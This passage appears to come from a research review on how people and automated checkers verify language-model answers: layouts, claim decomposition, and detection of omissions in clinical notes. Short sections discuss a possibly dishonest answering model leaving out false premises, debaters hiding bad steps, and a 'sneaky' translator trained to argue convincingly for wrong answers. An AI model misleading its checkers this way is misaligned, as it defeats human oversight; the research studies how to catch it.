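With these results, highlights raise overall accuracy if *m* is above about 75%. Nguyen and colleagues use this formula to estimate that highlights would help on most of the tasks they studied, because the models usually answer correctly. For a model that is right 90% of the time, overall accuracy would rise from 78.2% to 81.5%. But out of every 1,000 answers, readers would accept 45 wrong ones instead of 28, so highlights would make things worse for users who check answers to catch errors.

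One rule in the experiment probably makes highlights look worse than they are. If a student ran out of time, Nguyen and colleagues recorded the verdict as "incorrect" because the student had failed to verify the answer. That verdict was scored as a success whenever the answer was wrong. Students with plain text were slower and so probably ran out of time more often, which would have raised their score on wrong answers and lowered it on correct ones. The rule could explain some of the 17-point gap in errors caught, but probably not all of it. The results also varied a lot between students, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 points.

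Highlights can draw attention to the correct parts of an answer. One question asked how much more money a man needed for a music festival that cost ¥420, when he had ¥90 and a youth club would pay a fifth of the cost. The model highlighted the relevant facts and correctly calculated the club's share as ¥84, but never subtracted this from the cost, so it answered ¥330 instead of ¥246. A skipped step can't be highlighted, and readers who accepted this answer could see that every highlighted number matched the question.

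An earlier fact-checking experiment found a similar pattern. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to judge difficult claims with different kinds of help. People who read ChatGPT's explanation of each claim were right 74% of the time, compared with 59% for people without help. But when the explanation was wrong, their accuracy fell from 87% to 35%, which is worse than guessing and worse than the 49% that people managed on the same claims without help. People who read Wikipedia passages instead were right about 54% of those claims, but took two and a half minutes per claim rather than one.

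### The layouts people prefer

Asking users which layout helps them most gives unreliable answers. Wen and colleagues showed programmers pairs of split programs and asked which would be easier to repair, without having them do the repair. A majority vote of three programmers picked the better split 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. GPT-4 was right 78.1% of the time when it had examples from real repairs. People could still benefit from a good split even if they can't recognise one in advance.

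In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) found a similar gap between preference and performance. Their 50 participants compared six formats that GPT-5 had produced for arithmetic, logic and factual questions:

- an answer with little or no reasoning
- an ordinary chain of reasoning steps
- the chain that reached the most common answer among several, with a score for how many agreed
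- a plan followed by its execution
- a series of subproblems, each building on the last
- a general template applied to the problem

Participants preferred plans and subproblems, but they were better at detecting and locating errors in an ordinary chain of steps. They also raised more false alarms on correct reasoning in the formats they preferred. They trusted those formats highly and showed little willingness to verify them.

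This result is a reason not to assume that more structure is always better, but it is weaker evidence about layout than the other experiments. GPT-5 wrote a separate solution in each format, so the wording and reasoning differed as well as the arrangement. Lim and colleagues kept only the 27 of 140 candidate problems that GPT-5 had answered correctly in all six formats, which favours easier problems, and then inserted errors into some of the solutions. On the factual questions, they put errors only into the subproblem and template formats, so a comparison over all the questions partly mixes the effect of format with that of subject.

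People can also prefer the layout they perform best with. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the graph had the highest accuracy and the highest satisfaction ratings. Perhaps people judge a layout better after using it ten times than after glancing at it, but nobody has tested this explanation.

### Reasoning with a hundred steps

All the maths solutions in these layout experiments were short. Reasoning models often write much longer solutions, in which they try several approaches, reverse some conclusions and return to earlier results. Dividing such a solution into steps still leaves the reader with many things to check.

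Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026), in *When the Chain Breaks*, built ReasonDiag, a system that tries to direct readers to the steps that need checking. It treats each sentence in a chain of reasoning as a step, removes those that make no checkable claim, and uses a language model to identify which earlier steps each remaining one relies on. It searches the web for evidence on factual claims and uses a logic program to check whether steps follow from their premises. For example, if a chain includes the claim that the Hubble Space Telescope went into orbit in 1992, the search can reveal the mistake, and the system can then show that the calculation "2025 − 1992" depends on it. Readers see the suspect steps in red, with lines tracing each error forward to the answer.

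One participant, a mathematics undergraduate, used it on a calculation with 97 steps. She selected the final answer, followed the red lines back, and found that the model had borrowed one from the thousands digit without reducing that digit. Another participant examined an answer about the Yankees player with the most walks in 1977. The model first recalled a statistic with the words "but I'm not sure", then later repeated it as fact without finding new evidence, so a reader who saw only the later step would not have known about the doubt.

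Sixteen people tried the system and rated it 6.25 out of 7 on average for locating wrong steps. That is encouraging, but it is little evidence of whether they found more errors, since Chen and colleagues had no comparison group reading plain text and did not measure how often participants were right. Ratings can't replace that measurement, because preference predicted performance poorly in other studies.

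Chen and colleagues measured the accuracy of the automatic flags on 13 chains with 1,171 checkable sentences that people had labelled. On average, the system flagged 80% of the faulty sentences in a chain, but only 31% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. GPT-5 with a simple instruction to look for errors flagged 66% of the faulty sentences, and 43% of the sentences it flagged were faulty. Chen and colleagues chose to accept more false alarms in order to miss fewer errors, because a reader can dismiss a false flag more easily than search the whole chain for a missed error.

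That is sensible as long as readers check the flags. A little under half of the false alarms came from errors that spread from one step to the steps that depend on it, so wrongly rejecting one early step can lead the system to flag many later ones. Readers can dismiss the whole group at once if they trace it back to that step, but those in a hurry may see so many flags that they conclude the answer is worthless.

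Participants could also spot a suspect step more easily than they could understand what was wrong with it. They diagnosed factual errors quickly when the system showed them evidence, but subtle logical errors took longer and sometimes required knowledge of the subject. Some participants found the display hard to read when one step had links to many others.

### The missing test under a time limit

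No published experiment appears to have compared people checking the same solution as separate steps and as continuous prose under a fixed time limit. The closest is the test by Nguyen and colleagues, which had a two-minute limit and kept the words the same, but varied only the highlights.

The results without a time limit may not hold for people in a hurry. Students in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues took about a minute to check four to seven steps, or roughly nine to 15 seconds per step. Many would have run out of time under the 45-second limit that Kirchner and colleagues used. Under such a limit, a display that reveals one step at a time could be a handicap, because readers can't skip straight to a suspicious line.

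Such a test would be fairly simple to run. The two versions could contain identical sentences, with line breaks and step numbers added to only one, and half of the solutions could be wrong. The researchers would preferably count unfinished judgements separately instead of as rejections. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 70% to 80% in errors caught, they would need roughly 290 judgements of flawed solutions for each layout. They would need the same number of judgements of correct solutions to detect a rise in false alarms from 20% to 30%. Each group would have to be somewhat larger if the same people judged several solutions. Zhou and colleagues had about 280 judgements of flawed solutions per layout, so an experiment of similar size with more correct solutions could come close to answering the question for short maths problems.

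## Should the answering model or the checker do the splitting?

Whoever splits an answer influences which of its errors the checker sees. The chatbot's reply about Marie Curie gave 1908 as the year of her second Nobel Prize and concluded that she was 41 when she received it. In fact she was 44, and the year was 1911. The answering model, the checker or a third model could split this reply, and each could lose the wrong year in a different way:

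| Who splits | Pieces that reach the checker | What happens to the wrong year |
|---|---|---|
| The answering model | Curie was born in November 1867. She was 41 when she received her second Nobel Prize. | The model leaves it unstated |
| The checker's decomposer | Curie received her second Nobel Prize in December 1911. She was 41 when she received it. | The decomposer corrects it |
| A third model | Curie was born in 1870. She received her second Nobel Prize in 1911. 1911 − 1870 = 41. | The third model finds another route to 41 |

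A careful checker would still reject something in each list. With the answering model's list, it could look up Curie's age and find that 41 is wrong, but it couldn't tell why. With the list from the checker's own decomposer, it would approve a date the chatbot never gave. With the third model's list, it would blame the chatbot for a wrong date of birth, although the chatbot gave the right one.

### Letting the answering model choose

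The answering model may be best able to explain what each step of its argument depends on. It can specify that Curie's age depends on two dates and on her birthday having passed, whereas a decomposer that sees only the reply has to guess. In Kirchner and colleagues' training game, the prover likewise writes its own checkable solution.

But the answering model also decides what to leave out. It may skip a premise because the premise seems obvious or, if the model is dishonest, because the premise is false. The physics debates run by Barnes and Christiano also showed that a debater can arrange an argument so that nobody can find the bad step.

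One defence is to require that the pieces support the conclusion by themselves. Nothing in the answering model's list above supports the age of 41, so the checker can ask for the missing date. This doesn't catch the omission of a claim that nothing else depends on. If the model left Curie's 1903 prize off its list, the remaining pieces would still support the conclusion.

The checker therefore also has to compare the list with the original reply. Software can do some of this. The test by Tran and colleagues, which checks that every name, date and number in a sentence also appears in the claims, would detect the missing 1908 but not a missing "therefore".

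### What the checker's decomposer loses

If the checker uses its own decomposer, the answering model can't choose how to split its answer, but the decomposer makes mistakes too. Liu and colleagues had four people with fact-checking experience examine 451 facts that SAFE, Google DeepMind's pipeline, had extracted from answers to 14 real user requests. They found that 12.7% of the facts were incomplete. Of those, about half had lost a condition, 38% contained something ambiguous, and 6% left out one side of a comparison.

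SAFE also missed an average of 1.24 facts per answer and extracted 24.5. Liu and colleagues use "missing fact" to mean a lost connection between statements, such as one event causing another or happening before it.

Their own pipeline, VeriFact, takes SAFE's list and adds a repair stage. Three language models look for incomplete and missing facts, and VeriFact rewrites or adds a fact if any of the three reports a problem. Individually, the models agreed poorly with the human annotators (average kappa 0.33), but together they found 89% of the incomplete facts and 85% of the missing ones. They also flagged some good facts, which Liu and colleagues consider a minor problem because rewriting can leave a good fact intact.

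VeriFact was tested on answers chosen because SAFE often handled them badly. GPT-4o judged 56.7% of SAFE's facts incomplete, compared with 22.5% of VeriFact's, and missing facts per answer fell from 1.22 to 0.76. GPT-4o was also one of the three models VeriFact used to look for faults, so it may have favoured facts it had helped to repair. This probably explains little of the improvement, because a version that used only the other two models did almost as well, with 26.3% of facts incomplete.

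Incomplete facts also affected the verdicts. When annotators completed the facts by hand and the pipeline checked them again, 24.9% of the verdicts changed. Far fewer facts were supported and more were contradicted, so incomplete extraction had mostly been hiding errors in these answers.

### Why the error rates differ so much

A 2026 audit by Bouchard and colleagues is far more reassuring. Two of them read 410 claims that Gemini 2.5 Flash had extracted from 15 encyclopedic answers. All but one (99.8%) were faithful to the answer, and 13 (3.2%) were hard to interpret without the surrounding text. The model missed only three claims, for a recall of about 99.3%.

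Part of the gap comes from what each study counted. Bouchard and colleagues asked whether a claim made sense by itself, and a claim often still makes sense after losing its condition. For example, "The price of gold could fall by 20–50%" is clear without the condition that demand for gold jewellery disappears. Counting only the ambiguous facts in the sample of 451 lowers the rate from 12.7% to 4.8%, which is not far from 3.2%.

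The studies also used different texts. Bouchard and colleagues used answers about people, chemical elements, scientific laws, nerves and mountains, which consist largely of separate facts. Real user requests often call for explanations, which contain more conditions and causes that a decomposer can lose. Liu and colleagues also searched specifically for lost connections, using software that highlighted words missing from the extracted facts. Someone reading the list without that software could easily overlook a missing connection.

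The choice of extractor matters as well. *Peerify* (2026), which checks claims in scientific peer reviews, compared a cheap extractor with two OpenAI models. The cheap extractor had an F1 score of 0.707, against 0.895 and 0.915 for the OpenAI models, mostly because it missed more claims. Its precision appears to have been 0.889, which would mean it found only about 59% of the claims. *Peerify* still favours the cheap extractor because this stage processes so much text. A checker with limited computing power may also have to rely on a cheap extractor.

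A published error rate may describe a first attempt or a pipeline that people have repeatedly repaired. *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026) reports three rounds of human auditing for a system that evaluates research agents. Auditors found problems in 71% of the units they reviewed in the first round, about 46% in the second and about 4% in the third. These figures include faults in reading web pages and verifying claims as well as in splitting.

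The two studies of extraction used only 14 requests and 15 answers, so neither rate is a safe estimate for another pipeline. Someone building a checker would do better to audit a few dozen answers from their own pipeline, counting lost conditions and connections as well as unclear pronouns.

### Copying claims word for word

To prevent silent corrections, Oukelmoun and colleagues require their extractor to copy even claims that seem implausible, wrong or contradictory, and forbid it from using outside knowledge. *Averaging Bias* (2026) instead hides the source document from the decomposer. This stops the decomposer from taking a correct date from the source, though it might still supply the date from its training.

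Exact copying can leave pronouns in the claims without the people or things they refer to. Oukelmoun and colleagues identify such pronouns as the main bottleneck in their pipeline because they produce false contradictions. They did not test the copying rule separately, so their results don't show how many silent corrections it prevents.

Their pipeline also limits the length of the list:

maximum number of claims = the smaller of 10 and 4 × the number of sentences.

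Any answer of three or more sentences can therefore have at most ten claims. That may be enough for a short summary, but a biography with 40 claims would lose at least 30 of them before checking began.

### Scoring the list of claims

Another option is to let the decomposer rewrite freely and then test the result. Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, uses three scores, which come from models trained to judge whether one text supports another:

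completeness = probability that the original text and its pieces match in full,

correctness = pieces that the original text supports ÷ all pieces,

semantic entropy = −Σ *p* log *p*,

where *p* is the share of pieces in each group of overlapping pieces.

If a reply says Curie received a second Nobel Prize in 1908 and the decomposer changes the date to 1911, correctness should fall, since the reply does not support the new date. If the decomposer writes only that Curie received a second Nobel Prize, every piece is still correct, but completeness should fall because the date is missing. Semantic entropy is lower when pieces repeat each other. Four distinct pieces score about 1.39, two pairs of paraphrases score 0.69, and an undivided text scores 0.

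A high entropy score does not by itself show that an answer was split well. A small Llama model had the highest entropy in Huang's comparison, 2.62, but only 11% of its pieces were correct. Huang also trained small decomposers with the three scores as rewards, and the largest reached 93.7% for completeness and 99.0% for correctness.

These good scores did not lead to better fact-checking. All seven checkers Huang tested had lower balanced accuracy with the trained decomposer's pieces than with the whole text. The best checker, a version of MiniCheck, fell from 74.7% to 72.4%. Huang attributes the decline to the rule that every piece must pass, which means one unimportant, hard-to-verify piece can make a true text fail. That is plausible, but the good scores may also be weak evidence about long answers, because the texts used to test the decomposers averaged only about 1.5 pieces each.

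### Adding a translator

In the third arrangement, a model that neither wrote the answer nor judges it does the splitting. This model can learn from human repairs, as in Wen and colleagues' programming experiment, or from a checker's confidence, as in Lu and colleagues' work. Kim and Lee instead trained a translator to rewrite another model's solutions so that a small verifier could check them.

A solver is first trained only to reach right answers to grade-school maths problems, then kept fixed. A translator reads the problem and the solver's solution. In its faithful role, the translator must keep the solver's final answer, even if wrong. In its sneaky role, it sees the correct answer and must argue convincingly for a different one. The translator and the checker take turns training, as in OpenAI's game.

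Let *V′* be the verifier's score for a translation, relative to other translations of the same solution. In the faithful role,

reward = *V′* if the translation keeps a right answer and *V′* is above 0,

reward = −*V′* if the translation keeps a wrong answer and *V′* is above 0,

reward = −2 otherwise.

A translator that silently corrects the solver's answer therefore gets −2. The minus sign in the second line also discourages the translator from making a wrong solution look very convincing. Kim and Lee prove that, in an idealised version of the game, an outcome is stable exactly when the translator keeps the solver's answers and the verifier accepts all the translator's correct solutions and rejects every incorrect solution, whoever wrote it.

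The translator kept the solver's final answer on 99.8% of 1,024 test problems. Its accuracy was 56.9%, almost matching the solver's, compared with 22.3% when one model both solved the problems and wrote the checkable solutions. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also measured faithfulness only by the final answer, so the steps could differ from the original without affecting the 99.8%.

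One of their examples shows how much this can matter. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the problem is to find the total. The solver calculates 126 for today, adds 42 and answers 168. After eight rounds of training, the faithful translation gives the numbers for yesterday and today and answers 168 without showing the addition. The sneaky translation gives the same two numbers but answers 126.

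Both translations thus contain the same two correct steps. A checker who only checks whether the answer appears in the last step would accept the sneaky version and reject the faithful one. To judge them properly, the checker has to return to the question and do the missing addition. The translator was instructed to explain every step and make no leaps. This single example doesn't show how often the translator drops steps, but Kim and Lee report that its solutions generally became shorter over the rounds.

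A translator can also hide bad reasoning by replacing it with good reasoning. If the solver reaches the right answer through an invalid argument, a valid translation still proves the answer, which may be all the user needs, but it doesn't show that the solver reasoned well. The risk is greater with a biography, because the user may read the original reply after a checker has approved a corrected version. The user should receive the version that was checked.

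None of these studies tested whether a checker finds more errors when the answering model splits the answer or when the checker does. Kim and Lee's experiment comes closest to comparing who writes the pieces, but its 56.9% and 22.3% figures measure how often the models were right, not how many errors a checker caught.

Without such a test, I think the choice should depend on how much the checker trusts the answering model. If the main worry is honest mistakes, the model's account of its argument is useful because it shows which steps depend on which. If the model might be trying to mislead, the checker should do the splitting and treat the model's account as more claims to check.

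### Writing questions in advance

A checker can also prepare its questions before it sees the answer, so the answering model can't influence them. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) has a model write yes-or-no criteria from the user's request alone, covering everything a perfect answer would need. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also gives the model that writes the criteria an ideal answer. For the Curie question, one criterion would probably be whether the reply gives 1911 as the year of her second prize.

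Questions written in advance would not cover a third Nobel Prize that the chatbot had invented, so they can add to a list of the answer's own claims but can't replace it. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) shows the model a set of answers before it writes the criteria. This makes unexpected content easier to cover, but also lets the answers influence the criteria.

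Automatically generated checks can require more than the assignment does. *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026) compared ways of judging a set of reports, some of which had missed a finding. With no checklist, the three judging models passed every correct report but also 75% to 100% of those with a missed finding. With a list of 12 generated checks, the judges caught every flaw but passed at most 4.2% of the correct reports. Most of the checks that failed a correct report required something outside the assignment, such as a recommendation to disable anonymous access. With hand-written checks, the judges passed at least 95.8% of the correct reports.

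Some of the most useful questions are about what an answer implies. *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims* (Chen, Sriram and colleagues, 2022) gives an example from a 2020 speech by Joe Biden. Biden said that violent crime fell 15% while he was vice president and that the murder rate was up 26% that year under Donald Trump. Both figures were correct, but they covered different crimes over different lengths of time. If a decomposer extracts only the two figures, the checker will find nothing wrong, because the problem is the implied comparison between them.

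Chen and colleagues had people break such claims into yes-or-no questions, guided by a professional fact-checker's explanation. Some questions were literal, such as whether the murder rate had risen by 26%, and others were implied, such as whether the two figures were comparable. A model given only the claim produced 74% of the literal questions but 18% of the implied ones. With the fact-checker's explanation, it produced 95% and 50%. But a weak checker won't have that explanation until someone else has checked the claim.

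## Are omissions caught when an answer is checked in pieces?

Checking an answer in pieces can't reveal what it left out, because all the pieces come from the answer. The corrected reply about Marie Curie, for example, would pass every check without mentioning radium. A decomposer can lose claims too, but a checker could still find those by rereading the original text.

A checker can notice what is missing from an answer only by comparing it with something else, such as a source document, a list of required facts or the checker's own knowledge of the subject.

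### Scores that barely move

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measured how scores change when an answer omits its most important fact. GPT-4o answered 6,733 questions in a paragraph each, then rewrote every answer twice, once to remove the key information and once to make it false. Asked which tribe Geronimo led, it first answered Apache. The first rewrite describes his resistance to American and Mexican forces without naming the tribe, and the second names the Sioux.

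The table shows average scores for the 3,000 questions that have one specific answer. GPT-4o classified which claims and facts were vital. For recall, it also listed facts from documents on the subject.

| Score | Original answer | Key information missing | Key information wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore (precision, all claims) | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| Precision, vital claims only | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
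| Recall, all listed facts | 27.7% | 19.1% | 23.5% |
| Recall, vital facts only | 52.4% | 27.5% | 36.7% |

FActScore did not fall when the key information was removed, even though the rewrites had lost about a quarter of their claims. Counting only the vital claims helps catch false information, which lowered precision by 24 points. Missing information lowered it by less than one point, because a claim that isn't in the answer can't reduce precision. F1@K would reflect only the drop in the number of supported claims, not which claims were missing.

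Recall does fall when an answer omits listed facts, because the list does not depend on the answer. But an average over thousands of answers doesn't show whether a particular one is incomplete. Wanner and colleagues also tried flagging every answer that lacked at least one vital fact. This flagged 68.1% of the answers with missing information, but also 54.3% of the originals. For open-ended requests, such as a biography, the figures were 91.2% and 87.2%. Ranking facts such as someone's birthplace and occupation by importance is hard, so the list for an open-ended request had about ten vital facts instead of three, and nearly every answer missed at least one.

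### Missing steps and missing lines

A missing premise should be easier to notice than a missing fact about radium, because it leaves a conclusion without support. Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, tested this with 800 people recruited online. Each participant saw one image with a short scenario, a model's moral judgement about it, and the model's reasoning. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers removed a critical premise or step, introduced a contradiction or invented a detail.

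Participants flagged an error in 39.4% of the reasoning chains with an omission, compared with 69.0% of those with a contradiction and 66.3% of those with an invention. They also wrongly flagged an error in 15.5% of the sound chains. Balanced accuracy was therefore about 62% for omissions, 77% for contradictions and 75% for inventions.

The wording of the question may have lowered the figure for omissions. Participants had to say whether the reasoning contained "a factual or logical error", and someone who notices a skipped step might not call it an error. Park and colleagues add that some missing steps may have seemed too obvious to mention. Part of the gap could therefore be disagreement about what counts as a flaw.

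Even so, the omissions people missed affected how they saw the answer. In 27.5% of the omission cases, the participant missed the flaw and also agreed with the judgement or trusted the model, about twice the rate for contradictions and inventions. Confident wording lowered the share of chains that participants flagged from 47.0% to 40.5% on average, and the effect seemed strongest for omissions.

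Six models that can read images had the same difficulty. They caught 30% to 68% of the omissions, compared with 70% to 94% of the contradictions and 50% to 88% of the inventions. Repeating the check didn't help much. In a test with five attempts per item, the checker found the omission in 28.4% of attempts. It found only 42% of the omissions at least once, compared with the roughly 81% expected if its misses had been independent.

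Telling the model what to look for helped more. It caught 31% of the omissions with a generic prompt and 79% with a prompt that described the possible types of error. It flagged 20% of the sound chains with either prompt. With a prompt aimed specifically at omissions, it caught 90% of them but flagged half of the sound chains.

Models can miss an omission even when they have the complete original to compare with. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave 14 models a full text and a copy with about a tenth of its lines deleted, and asked for the missing lines. The texts were poems, number sequences and changes to computer code. Answers were scored by F1, which penalises both deleted lines the model fails to list and lines wrongly listed as missing. The best model averaged 71.2, and none scored above 40.0 on code.

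Added lines were far easier to find than deleted ones. GPT-4.1-mini scored about 99 at finding Harry Potter lines inserted into poems, but 30.2 at finding deleted lines. Models also tended to do worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests they may struggle to notice when an answer lacks only one fact.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and an ordinary file-comparison program would have found every deleted line. The experiment is more useful for suggesting why language models miss omissions. They use a mechanism called attention to draw on relevant parts of their input, and a deleted line leaves nothing to draw on. When Fu and colleagues put a marker wherever a line was missing, scores rose by 35.7% on average.

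### Clinical notes with one fact removed

Nobody can mark the gaps in a real answer without already knowing what is missing. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models find omissions without such markers, using notes of the kind that AI scribes draft from recordings of medical consultations. A common way to check such a note is to give it to a second model, the judge, along with the transcript. Fox, the lead author, works for Composo, which builds evaluation tools, and the team designed one of the methods that did well in the study.

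The team needed notes with exactly one known omission. They could not use clinicians' notes as the standard, because an automated audit found important discrepancies with the transcript in all 98 notes it examined. They therefore used models to extract the facts from each transcript and repair the notes to match. They then produced 293 notes with one fact removed and 202 with something added or altered, and paired each with its intact version.

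Fox and colleagues tried eight designs for the judge, which combined three choices:

- whether it looked only for unsupported statements or also for missing information
- whether it answered yes or no or gave a score from 0 to 10
- whether it answered once or eight times

Each design's score is how often the judge rated the flawed note below its intact version. Ties counted as half, so guessing would score 0.5. The eight designs scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content but only 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions.

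In practice, a judge sees a note without an intact version to compare it with. The design that did best on the paired test flagged 8.3% of the notes with an omission and 6.5% of the intact ones, a difference that could be due to chance. A yes-or-no design flagged 42.3% and 32.1%, respectively. It caught more omissions mainly because it flagged more notes of both kinds.

Better instructions helped a little. The prompt for one judge in Composo's own products included the line "Omissions are NOT errors". Deleting it didn't help, but then adding an instruction to report important omissions raised detection from 13.1% to 25.6%, while false alarms stayed at 12.1%. Park and colleagues saw a much larger gain from describing the types of error. A good clinical note leaves out much of what people say in a consultation, so important omissions may be harder to distinguish from sensible cuts.

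The choice of model mattered too. Gemini 3.1 Pro, asked once for a score, flagged 19.9% of the notes with an omission and 2.1% of the intact ones. It was still much better at detecting added or altered content, scoring 0.96 on the paired test compared with 0.68 for omissions.

### Splitting the source instead of the answer

A more effective remedy is for the checker to split the source into facts and look for each one in the answer. Instead of asking "Is anything missing?", the checker asks a series of questions such as "Does the note record the patient's allergy to clindamycin?"

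Schumacher, Rosenthal and colleagues (2023), in *MED-OMIT*, used this approach to score summaries of conversations between doctors and patients. GPT-4 listed the facts in a conversation, identified those missing from the summary and gave each a weight:

weight of a missing fact = the larger of its importance and 1 ÷ *n*,

where importance is 1, 0.5 or 0.1, and *n* is the number of facts that support or count against a diagnosis in the same way. The total weight is the summary's omission score.

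The summary for one patient with fatigue and dizziness left out five facts, whose weights added up to 1.8. Her low haemoglobin, which could explain the fatigue, had a weight of 1, and her slightly reduced heart function had a weight of 0.5. The other three, including a trip to Vermont and a meal of two cheeseburgers, had weights of 0.1 each. The 1 ÷ *n* term gives more weight to facts that look trivial but are the only evidence for an unlikely diagnosis. For example, a taste for iceberg lettuce rarely matters, but it could be the one fact that suggests a listeria infection.

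Three doctors reviewed 330 of these facts. They agreed with GPT-4 80% of the time on whether a fact was missing, and 89.3% of the time on how important it was. The second figure may be too high, because the doctors saw GPT-4's rating before they gave their own. GPT-4 counted a fact as missing if the summary left out any part of it.

Fox and colleagues' pipeline uses the same idea to decide whether to flag a note:

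1. A model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, about 39 per consultation.
2. A second model removes duplicates and unsupported facts, then grades the rest as critical, supporting or peripheral.
3. A model decides whether the note contains each fact fully, partly or not at all, and the pipeline rechecks any that seem to be absent.
4. The pipeline flags the note if a critical fact is absent.

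This flagged 24.6% of the notes with an omission and 2.7% of the intact ones. It caught 39.7% of the omissions graded critical.

The team's other method puts a similar procedure into a single model call. The prompt, written by an automatic prompt optimiser, instructs the judge to list the facts in the transcript, check each against the note and then give a score. When the judge could reason at length and any score below 10 counted as a flag, it flagged 36.9% of the notes with an omission and 6.2% of the intact ones. It cost about five cents per note, compared with 45 cents for the pipeline. But the pipeline's flag includes the missing fact, which a doctor can check in seconds, whereas a doctor given only a score of 9 has to reread the note.

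The number of omissions the pipeline catches depends heavily on how its last step combines the verdicts. Intact notes contained 95.3% of the listed facts on average, and notes with an omission contained 92.9%, so one missing fact among about 38 barely changes an average score. On a subset of the notes, flagging any absent critical fact caught 20.6% of the omissions. Averaging the same verdicts caught only 7.6% at the same rate of false alarms.

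A longer list of facts doesn't solve the problem either. When the pipeline also flagged absent supporting facts, it caught 59.0% of the omissions but wrongly flagged 35.7% of the intact notes. A simpler method with about 62 unfiltered facts flagged nearly every intact note, because even good notes leave out many of those facts.

### How much comes from the list

A list of facts gives the judge more information, and checking the facts separately changes how it uses that information. Fox and colleagues tried to measure the two effects on 131 pairs of notes with and without an omission:

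| What the judge did | Paired score on omissions |
|---|---|
| Scored the whole note | 0.570 |
| Scored the whole note, with a list of facts | 0.634 |
| Scored the whole note, with more room to reason | 0.670 |
| Scored the whole note, with the list and more room to reason | 0.699 |
| Gave a separate verdict on each listed fact | 0.786 |

The list alone accounts for about 30% of the gain from 0.570 to 0.786. Separate verdicts account for the rest, and the judge did better with them than with the list and extra reasoning combined. This is fairly direct evidence that splitting a judgement helps, since the judge was the same model throughout and the lists were similar. The shares are uncertain because both rows for scoring with a list come from single runs and the last row used a slightly longer, unfiltered list.

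The benchmark also suits methods of this kind, since the team built it by listing facts from transcripts. Two checks offer some reassurance. The simpler method with 62 facts used different prompts and had the judge extract its own list, and it still scored 0.80 on the same pairs. A physician also reviewed ten notes on which the pipeline and the best whole-note judge disagreed, without knowing which method gave which verdict, and agreed with the pipeline on all ten, though this physician was one of the paper's authors.

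The advantage was smaller with Gemini, a stronger judge. The pipeline caught 22.1% of the omissions in this subset, compared with 16.5% when Gemini scored whole notes, with the same rate of false alarms.

### Omissions that still escape

Clinical notes often repeat important facts, so a note may still contain a fact after one statement of it is removed. The single call caught 53.3% of the omissions when no trace of the fact remained and 27.9% when a fragment remained. When the note still stated the fact in full elsewhere, the single call caught only four of 57 omissions, about the same as its false-alarm rate, and the pipeline caught none.

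Whether these should count as omissions is debatable. If an examination finding is missing from the examination section but appears in the diagnosis, someone who reads the entire note will still see it, but a doctor who reads only the examination section may conclude that the examination was normal. In 55 of the 61 such notes in the full collection, the surviving statement was under a different heading. Fox and colleagues suggest checking coverage section by section but haven't tested this.

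A list of source facts, like questions written in advance, doesn't cover anything the answer invents. On added or altered content, the pipeline's paired score was 0.66, lower than any of the eight whole-note designs, while the single call scored 0.98. The pipeline therefore needs a second check that compares the note's statements with the transcript.

Both methods raised far more false alarms on 261 real notes from three commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a verified omission, but also 22.4% of the notes in which an earlier review had found no errors. The single call flagged 85.1% of the first group and 44.2% of the second. Some of these false alarms may be real omissions that the earlier review missed.

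With a stricter threshold, chosen for the real notes, the single call flagged 32.2% of the notes with an omission and 5.2% of the others. The best whole-note judge flagged 29.9% and 9.8%, so the single call's remaining advantage was mostly fewer false alarms. If 150 of 1,000 notes had an omission, roughly the share in the scribes' notes, the single call would flag 48 of them, miss 102, and wrongly flag 44 of the other 850.

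### When there is no source document

Most questions to a chatbot don't come with a transcript, so the checker has to get the list of required facts another way, such as by writing criteria from the question or drawing on reference documents and other models' answers. This works best when the question has a definite answer. Someone who asks how many planets the solar system has can look for a number and easily see if it is missing, even if the reply names all eight planets.

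A checker could generalise this by asking whether any claim in the reply answers the question. In one example from Wanner and colleagues, an answer about a song had no vital claims left after the key information was removed. That would be easy to spot, but it seems to be unusual. Answers to questions of this kind averaged 4.3 vital claims before losing their key information and 3.6 after.

The list can also omit facts. Working from transcripts, Fox and colleagues' models recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had written down for the same consultations, excluding three consultations whose lists failed quality checks. A model that writes the list from the question alone has to rely on what it learned in training. A fact that neither this model nor the answering model learned will be missing from both the list and the answer.

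A person who knows the subject well may not need a list to notice omissions. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), ten scientists judged a language model's answers to questions about their own papers and noticed incomplete answers without being prompted. In an earlier phase, an expert called an answer about testing a microphone array accurate but incomplete because it left out the main test, which had taught the team most about improving the array.

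The same scientists were much worse at spotting invented citation details. Only one noticed any without prompting, while eight found such errors when given a checklist of error types. People who know a paper this well can notice a missing result more easily than a false page number.

An experiment with doctors also suggests that omissions aren't always harder to catch than other errors. PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* describes how Biro and colleagues gave 20 primary care physicians 18 patient messages with AI-drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained errors, and the researchers checked whether the physicians corrected them before sending. According to Fox and colleagues, the physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, roughly a quarter to a third of each.

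This conflicts with the results from Park and colleagues, whose participants caught omissions much less often than other errors. Biro and colleagues tested physicians on medical messages, whereas Park and colleagues tested online workers on moral scenarios. The physicians also had to edit the reply, which may have led them to think about what the patient needed to know. But four flawed drafts are too few to establish that the two kinds of error are equally hard to catch. Even among these experts, 13 to 15 of the 20 failed to deal adequately with the errors, according to epocrates, a medical information service.

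## Can every piece be true and the answer still mislead?

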